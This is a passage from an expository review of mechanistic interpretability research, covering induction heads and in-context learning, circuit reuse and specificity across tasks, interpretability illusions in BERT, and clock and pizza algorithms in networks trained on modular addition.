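In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) found more support for the importance of induction heads when they removed heads from every layer. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. Scores on 19 few-shot tasks fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5% respectively. Removing the same number of random heads changed scores by +17.0%, −4.2% and −4.0%. The 17% improvement suggests that results for the smallest model are noisy, but the larger two show a clear difference. Sabry and Belz also cite an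 earlier study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing a small fraction of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

Neither experiment protected function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt could attribute the damage to heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads. Some of Sabry and Belz's tasks also ask the model to select an item from a list, where copying clearly helps. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to classify a head that scores well on both tests. Counting it as an induction head is reasonable, but then it is hard to tell whether the head is useful because it copies.

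### Are induction heads needed during training?

A mechanism could matter to a model's development even if the finished model hardly uses it. Yin and Steinhardt studied seven models from the open Pythia series, using versions saved at many stages of training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, but function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores at first and lost them as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction.

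Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some function-vector heads lose their high induction scores. The first is that induction may help a head learn something better, after which the head stops doing induction. The second is that these heads may be polysemantic, doing both induction and function-vector work, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that function-vector heads without high induction scores are important for few-shot accuracy. The first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the first explanation by preventing induction heads from forming and seeing whether function-vector heads still develop.

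Şahin and colleagues did something close to this. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same text, but one received no training signal at the positions where copying would have given the right answer. Formally, they ignored the loss at position j whenever

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ) for some earlier i

The model still read those tokens and could use them as context, but had less to gain from learning to copy.

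With this method, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model by the end of training. To check whether the reduced training signal was responsible, the researchers trained a third model, ignoring the same number of positions but choosing them at random. At step 5,000, it repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the one with copying suppressed, so the reduced signal didn't cause the drop.

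Few-shot learning survived on the 34 abstractive tasks they tested:

| | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on abstractive tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same, with examples that never contain the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last row is necessary because some tasks, such as labeling sentences, have only a few possible answers. When the right label appears among the examples, the model can succeed by copying a common label. On the three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model scored 39.2% in the usual test but only 4.7% when the examples never contained the right answer. Its apparent advantage on these tasks came largely from copying.

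The model with copying suppressed had no sudden jump in induction heads, but it acquired abstractive abilities at about the same time as the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered. Token-loss difference got worse as the copying-suppressed model trained, so anyone relying on that measure would have concluded that in-context learning had failed to develop. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the measure only at positions where copying doesn't help, the sudden jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

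So the jump in 2022 was probably mostly a jump in copying. Olsson and colleagues were right to worry that two things might appear together without one producing the other. But the experiment can't show how much an ordinary model uses induction, because a network that can't easily learn one method may learn another. It also doesn't fully rule out the stepping-stone explanation, since some induction remained. Previous-token heads are useful for other things, such as assembling a word that spans several tokens, and later heads can use their labels even when training doesn't reward copying.

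Equal scores were also fairly easy to reach, because neither model was good at many of the tasks. Both scored below 7% on translation. A stricter version of the training, which also ignored near-repetitions, reduced copying by 89% but removed more than half of the training signal. The resulting model did worse than the ordinary one on most of the tasks where they differed, but better on most when the examples excluded the right answer. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. It is unknown whether the result holds for much larger models or for tasks that need more complex reasoning.

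Sabry and Belz instead encouraged copying by mixing short random sequences, each followed by a repeat, into the text used early in training. At the two smaller model sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on the tasks most like Yin and Steinhardt's. This may be partly because the artificial sequences displaced some natural text in the other models' training. Removing induction heads also generally did less damage in the models trained to copy, perhaps because the extra heads were redundant. Sabry and Belz conclude that a mechanism can be easy to detect without being important to the model's performance.

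The number of induction heads is also a poor guide to copying ability. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that models of 1.7 billion parameters with a built-in copying module copied better than ordinary models, even though they formed four induction heads and the ordinary models formed 13 to 15.

### Where copying is enough

For some tasks, induction heads explain more than researchers expected. Park and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", in a four-by-four grid. They gave a language model a long list of words generated by moving at random between neighbouring squares. The model learned to predict words next to the current one in the grid. When the researchers averaged its activations for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed the same grid. Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations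 to reflect the grid, and that this allowed it to do the task.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Any two consecutive words in the list must be neighbours in the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" once, "bird" is a correct prediction the next time "apple" appears. A model that copies earlier pairs will therefore do well without representing the grid.

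To test this, Arditi ablated heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 of them. The score was the total probability the model gave to valid next words. Without ablation, it reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.2. Removing the top four induction heads reduced the score to about 0.60, and removing 32 reduced it to about 0.40. Removing two previous-token heads reduced it to below 0.60, and removing 32 reduced it to about 0.30. Removing 32 random heads only reduced it to about 0.85.

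The ablations also separated the grid in the activations from performance on the task. Without the 32 induction heads, the model did much worse but the grid remained. Without the 32 previous-token heads, the grid broke down. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the labels that previous-token heads add, since the previous word is always a neighbour. A small calculation supports this. Arditi gave each word a list of 4,096 random numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists:

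new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

The random lists had no visible structure when plotted, but after this one step the grid appeared.

Arditi acknowledges that the calculation is much simpler than a real model. Previous-token heads add a transformed version of the earlier word. They are also active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only late in the list. Induction may not account for the whole score either. Removing the top induction heads did not stop the model from improving as the list grew, either because weaker induction heads remained or because the model had another method.

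This model is larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested, so size alone can't explain why induction heads seemed dispensable in their larger models. The task matters at least as much, because Arditi's task can be solved by copying pairs of words, unlike many few-shot tasks. But size seems to matter even when the task stays the same. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance.

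### A broader kind of induction

The case against induction heads depends on identifying them with random tokens, which tests literal copying, but Olsson and colleagues had proposed something broader than that. Their translation head scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random text but only 0.20 for copying, so a test that emphasised copying could easily have missed it.

More recent work has found induction inside larger mechanisms. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, traced how models from three families apply an abstract rule to arbitrary tokens. The circuit turns the tokens into abstract variables, performs induction on those variables, and then retrieves the token that the answer stands for. Wessel could transfer activations from the induction stage between prompts with no tokens in common, so this stage can't simply be copying words. The contribution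 of individual heads grew up to eightfold as the number of examples rose from one to ten.

This partly supports the idea that induction heads can match things that are merely similar. But a two-head mechanism explains less if it is only the middle of a longer process in which other parts of the network turn words into abstract variables. The broader definition also makes the original claim harder to test. If any head that finds a useful precedent counts as an induction head, then induction heads will almost inevitably do most in-context learning.

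Other few-shot tasks may need a different description altogether. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced how information moved through the open model Gemma-2 2B on five tasks. In the lower layers, the model built a representation of each example that also drew on the examples before it. It then combined these representations to identify the task.

### The part recurs, but its importance varies

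Induction heads are very common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found a strong one in each, with scores from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But even on a copying task, removing the best induction head had a significant effect in only some of the models, and a weak or insignificant one in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. Models with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the trend wasn't statistically significant.

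Barez and colleagues describe induction in larger models as more complex but based on the same core principle. That is a fair description of the mechanism. Studying tiny transformers was therefore useful, because researchers correctly understood a component that recurred in models thousands of times larger. Induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models, as measured by loss, but it was a mistake to infer that they did so in large models and by other measures. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that the few attention heads shared by different tasks' circuits in one model had general-purpose roles, so an induction head may well be useful for other things. But finding the same head in a new model doesn't show how much any ability depends on it, so researchers have to measure that again for each model and each kind of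 task.

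## Does a part do the same job on every input and task?

If a language model did every task in a separate way, the circuits for all its tasks would together be as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, call this the most pessimistic case. Induction heads are some evidence against it, but they are simple components with a very general function. To find out whether models also reuse larger structures, Merullo and colleagues took a circuit that other researchers had worked out for one task and looked for it in a second.

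### How GPT-2 picks a name

The circuit completes passages like "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a toy to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues then found it in the larger GPT-2 medium. It works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
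2. Inhibition heads carry this information to the last word of the prompt and write a signal there against the repeated name.
3. Mover heads raise the score of whichever name they attend to. The signal steers their attention away from "John", so more of it goes to "Mary".

None of these steps involves grammar. The circuit chooses from a list of names by ruling out the one that occurs twice.

Both teams traced the circuit with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes one head's output, and the change spreads to everything downstream. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination and holds other later heads at their original values, which isolates the direct effect of one head on another. Merullo and colleagues first found the heads that most affected the answer, then the heads that most affected those, and so on backwards. They traced connections only between attention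 heads and let the MLP blocks respond freely, so their circuit for this task contains no MLP blocks.

Negative mover heads, which lower the score of whatever they attend to, behave differently in the larger model. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the right name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. In GPT-2 medium, the one active negative mover head attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong name. It affects the answer more than any other head does.

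### Many of the same heads choose a colour

The second task is to name the colour of one of several objects. The objects might be a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the question might be what colour the pencil is. Each prompt begins with a worked example to show that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

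The method for colours resembles the one for names. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared twice. Content gatherer heads carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads then copy a colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the accuracy of guessing randomly among three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

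The two circuits contained 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and one negative mover head mattered only for names, and three content gatherers mattered only for colours. The 78% figure depends on counting only the top 2% of heads at each stage, and the researchers say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

The researchers learned more from the heads that differed between tasks. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all three colours, including the right one, and slightly hurt performance. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised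 it to 78.1%.

The researchers used the right answers to decide where the inhibition heads should attend, so higher accuracy was to be expected. The mover heads are better evidence, because the researchers didn't intervene on them directly. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the account of the name circuit predicts. Inhibition heads therefore affect mover heads the same way in both tasks, but in the colour task they don't normally receive the information they need. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns reaches the end of the prompt too late for the inhibition heads to use.

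Some pairs of tasks overlap less. The researchers also studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model has to continue with a number above 32. MLP blocks do most of this comparison. Of the 18 components in the circuit for this task, only three were also in the circuit for names and four in the circuit for colours.

### Combining circuits

If models build complicated behaviour out of reusable pieces, it should be possible to combine circuits and get new abilities. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with ten operations on strings of symbols. Some of them edit one string:

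| Operation | Result for A B C |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C |
| Echo | A B C C |
| Repeat | A B C A B C |
| Reverse | C B A |
| Swap | C B A (only the first and last symbols change places, so longer strings differ from reverse) |
| Shift | B C A |

They trained a small model, with about 58 million parameters, to do all ten operations. For each operation, they then searched for a small set of activations that could reproduce the model's output while every other activation stayed at its average. The search minimised

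difference from the full model's output + λ × number of activations kept

where a larger λ favours smaller circuits. To test the method, they applied it to transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered exactly the right neurons.

The copy circuit was the smallest, and the other circuits largely contained it. The repeat circuit could copy strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit was poor at the other operations. This was easy to miss on the swap task, where the copy circuit scored 0.64 for similarity to the full model's output (1 is a perfect match). It scored that high because copying and swapping give the same symbols in the middle of a string. At the positions where the right answers differ, it scored only 0.01.

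High overlap also didn't make circuits interchangeable. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had more activations in common than most pairs did, yet they performed worse on one another's tasks than many other circuits. When Mondorf and colleagues combined circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one, the results were mixed:

| Circuits combined | Tested on | Accuracy separately | Accuracy combined |
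|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Neither could do it | 78% |
| Swap and reverse | Shift | Both lower than combined | 33% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% and 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% and 96% | 45% |

The first result is the most promising, because two circuits together did something that neither could do alone. But a combined circuit contains more of the original model, which can already do every operation, so some of the gain may come from its size. Adding a circuit can also damage an ability, as in the last row. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the second circuit moves the activations towards a state suited to a different operation. They see some modularity in these results but caution that the model is small and was trained on one artificial dataset, whose operations are all closely related.

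### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks can share components because the model solves them in the same way, or because every task depends on those components. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing tasks that have little in common. Li and Subramani did this in five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions.

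They wanted circuits to be consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter across examples of a task. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

Patching every part separately for thousands of prompts would have been too expensive, so Li and Subramani used two approximations. Each compares a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer, and scores a part roughly as follows:

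score = change in the part's activation × sensitivity of the answer to that activation

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) calculates the sensitivity with modified rules for tracing influence back through the layers.

The circuit for a single example consisted of the top 10% of parts by score. The circuit for a task consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its 1,000 single-example circuits. Li and Subramani then calculated three quantities, using separate examples to measure accuracy:

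reuse = average share of a single-example circuit that belongs to the task circuit

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the task circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

The random parts matched the circuit in number and type. Suppose, for example, that removing the addition circuit lowers the model's addition score by 60 percentage points, and that removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The specificity gap is then 2 points, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition, even though addition depends on it.

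Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to one task. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of the neurons that mattered for one example mattered for most of the others. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero did not remove this contrast. Neither kind of circuit is the stable set of parts dedicated to one task that people often hope for when they speak of "the circuit" for a behaviour.

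Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a circuit matters. The same components recurred across the logic examples, but removing them did little more harm than removing random ones. This may partly be because the models weren't good at the task. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, got about half of the true-or-false questions right, as it would by guessing, so it had no real ability to lose.

Whole components can be fairly specialised, at least for arithmetic. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the intended one. But for addition, it cut the model's accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

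One might hope that SAE features would combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the one model on which Li and Subramani tested this, the features behaved much like neurons:

| | Components | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91–100% on every task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

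Most of the features' advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. A dictionary with four times as many features didn't improve reuse on the three tasks tested. Feature circuits were also about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which is a practical advantage.

The indirect-object task helps explain why fine-grained circuits vary so much. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most examples had in common, the model still chose the right name every time. When they removed each example's top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, and that different examples use different features to select the name. This is compatible with the circuit in GPT-2, because the same heads could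 move information about Mary in one prompt and about Robert in another. Researchers would then find the same heads at work in every prompt, but with different features each time.

### Why overlap doesn't show a shared algorithm

MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between component circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. A circuit containing a tenth of the components has about 24, and under EAP-IG more than nine-tenths of those were MLP blocks. Any two circuits were therefore bound to be similar, and in one of the Gemma models the circuits for logic and for indirect objects were identical. Removing either of these is the same experiment, so the specificity gap between them has to be zero. This shows that both tasks need those blocks, but not what the blocks do for either one.

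Each of these blocks contains 9,216 neurons, and different tasks may use different neurons. Because of superposition, even tasks that use the same neurons may use different features. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same blocks but use them for unrelated computations. The specificity of the neuron circuits suggests this often happens.

Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama 3.2 3B, where all six task circuits had 17 components in common. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which they didn't analyse further. The other three were attention heads, whose attention they measured on 16 prompts per task:

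- One head sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink.
- Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, and often to the words that mattered most. In the indirect-object task, 47% of its attention went to names, and in addition, 34% went to digits.
- The third divided its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.

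These heads seem to do general work, such as finding relevant words. Li and Subramani read the overlap more favourably, suggesting that models may learn general operations that support many behaviours, which could partly explain why they generalise to new situations. If so, the shared components are worth studying for their own sake, and the lack of specificity isn't a defect in the method.

This would be good news for anyone hoping to understand a model from a few parts, but the number 17 makes the task look smaller than it is. The 14 shared MLP blocks contain about 115,000 neurons, half of all the MLP neurons in the model. Understanding them would be a huge project, and we might still not know how the model does addition rather than logic.

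Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including studies by Merullo and colleagues and by Mondorf and colleagues, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs them. This is a good reason not to rely on the 78% figure alone, but it is a weaker objection to the experiment on inhibition heads, which tested how one group of heads affects another. Merullo and colleagues also left MLP blocks out of the two circuits they compared, so these blocks can't explain the overlap they found. The small overlap with the year task shows that their method doesn't find the same heads for every task.

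There is a further problem with treating a circuit as a fact about the model, which is that the two attribution methods often disagreed. Their scores for the same components had an average correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits:

overlap = number of parts in both circuits / number of parts in either circuit

For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The methods may disagree partly because Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to estimate the effect of corrupting a component in a normal run, and RelP to estimate the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run. These effects can differ.

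These results may not extend to larger models, which might have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific. The tasks were also short, and none involved extended writing or multi-step reasoning. But training doesn't automatically make circuits more consistent. In OLMo 2 1B, a sixth model with published versions from throughout its training, component reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and mostly declined over the rest of the run, which totaled about 4 trillion tokens.

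### When a part's apparent role changes with the data

Researchers often work out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can go badly wrong. BERT is an older language model, and the neurons in this study are the 768 numbers in its final layer that summarise a sentence. The team collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and, for various neurons, looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated the neuron most.

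Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each dataset. In questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one dataset would have found a convincing explanation and no reason to doubt it.

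On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. To test whether such patterns were real, annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random selections, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore isn't evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent it.

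Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset's sentences occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences that score highest in any direction therefore often come from one small neighbourhood, and they resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with that direction. In another dataset, the highest-scoring sentences come from a different neighbourhood, so the direction's apparent meaning changes. Some annotators were also much more inclined than others to see patterns.

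Some directions had a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This held for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% across all four. Neuron 221 computed the same function throughout, but its description failed because it was based on too narrow a range of text. The researchers recommend testing such descriptions on several datasets.

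Later work has tried to choose neurons less prone to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, and argues that they should behave more consistently than neurons in general because they promote the same token whatever the context. The text that most strongly activated the neurons it studied also came from at least two parts of a varied collection. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead researchers if its highest activations all came from one kind of text, and it leaves weaker activations for future work.

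Explanations of attention heads can also be too narrow. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, answers multiple-choice questions. They wanted to know how it finds the label for the right answer when it knows that answer's text. Standard methods worked at this size and identified a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that directly affected the output. The team then tried to explain the features of some of these heads, called "correct letter" heads. On a wider range of prompts, including some with random answer labels, their explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. It seems to have been incomplete rather than wrong, unlike the accounts of neuron 221.

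A description of a head can fit two tasks but need changing for a third. Merullo and colleagues found that head 15 in layer 19 of GPT-2 medium copies names from the prompt in the indirect-object task and colours in the coloured-objects task. The same head also helps to complete "The capital of France is", but there it attends to "France" and raises the score of "Paris", a word that isn't in the prompt. To do this, the head uses information about France that earlier MLP blocks build up.

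This head also copies "brown" too often, even when the word appears only in the worked example at the start of the prompt. This causes a large share of the model's mistakes on the colour task. The researchers found the problem only because they tested the head on colours.

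## Do separately trained networks contain the same parts?

The circuit that picks a name in GPT-2 small also turns up in GPT-2 medium, although negative mover heads have opposite effects on the answer in the two models. Whether the two models have "the same circuit" depends on what has to match. Researchers have compared at least four things:

| What they compare | When it matches |
|---|---|
| Neurons | A neuron in one network is active on the same inputs as a neuron in the other |
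| Features | Both networks represent the same property, even if one uses a single neuron for it and the other a mixture |
| Algorithms | Both networks reach the answer by the same steps |
| Overall representations | A simple transformation, such as a linear one, turns one network's activations into the other's |

Two networks can represent the same features with different neurons. Suppose one network has a neuron for fur and a neuron for wheels, while a second has a neuron for fur plus wheels and a neuron for fur minus wheels. Adding or subtracting the second network's neurons recovers both features, so the features and the overall representations match, but no neuron has an exact counterpart. Two networks can also store the same features and combine them differently, or follow the same steps using different features. Both seem to happen even in tiny networks whose only task is adding numbers.

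### The evidence from image models

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality in 2020, their main examples were curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. They found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different designs. They also saw a couple of low-level features form in models trained on a different set of photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

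Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but highly correlated neurons can detect different features, as a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would. A proper test would require describing several features in detail, showing that they form in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. They had not done this. Their examples also came from early layers, where agreement is least surprising, since almost everyone accepts that the first layer of an image model learns the same simple edge and stripe detectors. They said further work would have to show whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

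### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is a good test case because the mathematics is well understood and researchers can train hundreds of networks to do it. Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer c.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did this in 2023. By their account, it first places each number on a circle:

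point for a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the number of hours on the clock and k is a whole number called the frequency. If p is 12 and k is 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, and if k is 5 they are 150 degrees apart. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

It finds sin(w(a+b)) in a similar way, and compares the result with the position of each possible answer:

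score for c = cos(w(a+b−c))

The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. But wrong answers can come close. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the wrong answer 2 scores 0.87 when the frequency k is 1 and −0.87 when k is 5. Adding the two scores gives a total of 2 for the right answer and 0 for this wrong one, so it helps a network to use several frequencies at once.

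Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and reported that similar networks often use another. The "pizza" method starts with the same circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find out which line (or which pair of opposite pizza slices) the midpoint is on. This avoids multiplying a by b. It needs only absolute values, which are easy to compute with ordinary neurons. The score becomes

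score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the method unreliable when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, and the clock method in one that learned its attention. When they kept only one circle in the first network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% with one circle but was 91.4% with three, as one would expect if each circle works on some inputs where the others fail.

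They then trained networks whose attention was part fixed and part learned, in varying proportions. As the learned share increased, the method switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some networks may have used both methods. All the networks they compared answered every example held back from training correctly, so testing their answers wouldn't have revealed the difference.

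Many networks did neither. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for future study. The threshold for counting a network as circular was strict, so some of the rest may have been nearly circular. Still, these figures do not fit well with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which cites this study among others when it calls the circle a robust regularity in networks that do modular addition.

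### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is the simplest example of what mathematicians call a group, a set whose members combine in pairs to give another member, and in which every member has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents each member a by a matrix M(a), multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each answer c:

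score for c = trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and here it is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

Each group has a limited number of basic sets of matrices that will work. In a network trained on rearrangements of five objects, two of these sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only the part of the scores that these two sets predicted, the network's loss on new examples fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the variation was mostly noise.

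Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks of different designs, trained on different groups, all used this algorithm. But the networks learned different sets from the menu, in different numbers and in a different order, even when only the random seed had changed. (The seed determines, among other things, the weights that training starts from.) The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share principles but each carries them out in its own way, and against strong universality, meaning that all networks trained in a similar way have the same features and circuits.

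Even the shared algorithm is in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues, but found that the networks worked with cosets instead. In arithmetic modulo 6, the sets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, each containing the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The disagreement is worrying for anyone who wants to compare algorithms across networks, because it arose even though Chughtai and colleagues had checked their account against the network's outputs, weights and activations and with ablations.

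### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues try to reconcile these findings by proposing a more abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. They argue that a network does something similar but less exact. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, and only the right answer is in every group. On this account, clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm.

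This description is specific enough to test, so the methods don't look alike merely because it is vague. It implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only logarithmically with p, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. They also found that when p has suitable factors, networks tend to use frequencies that give exact cosets. In most cases they could replace neurons with fitted sine waves without reducing accuracy, though the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

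Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the inputs are an exception. They use every available frequency, about p/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also didn't test groups that lie between modular addition and rearrangements.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks were never very different. They took the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. The input to such a neuron is approximately

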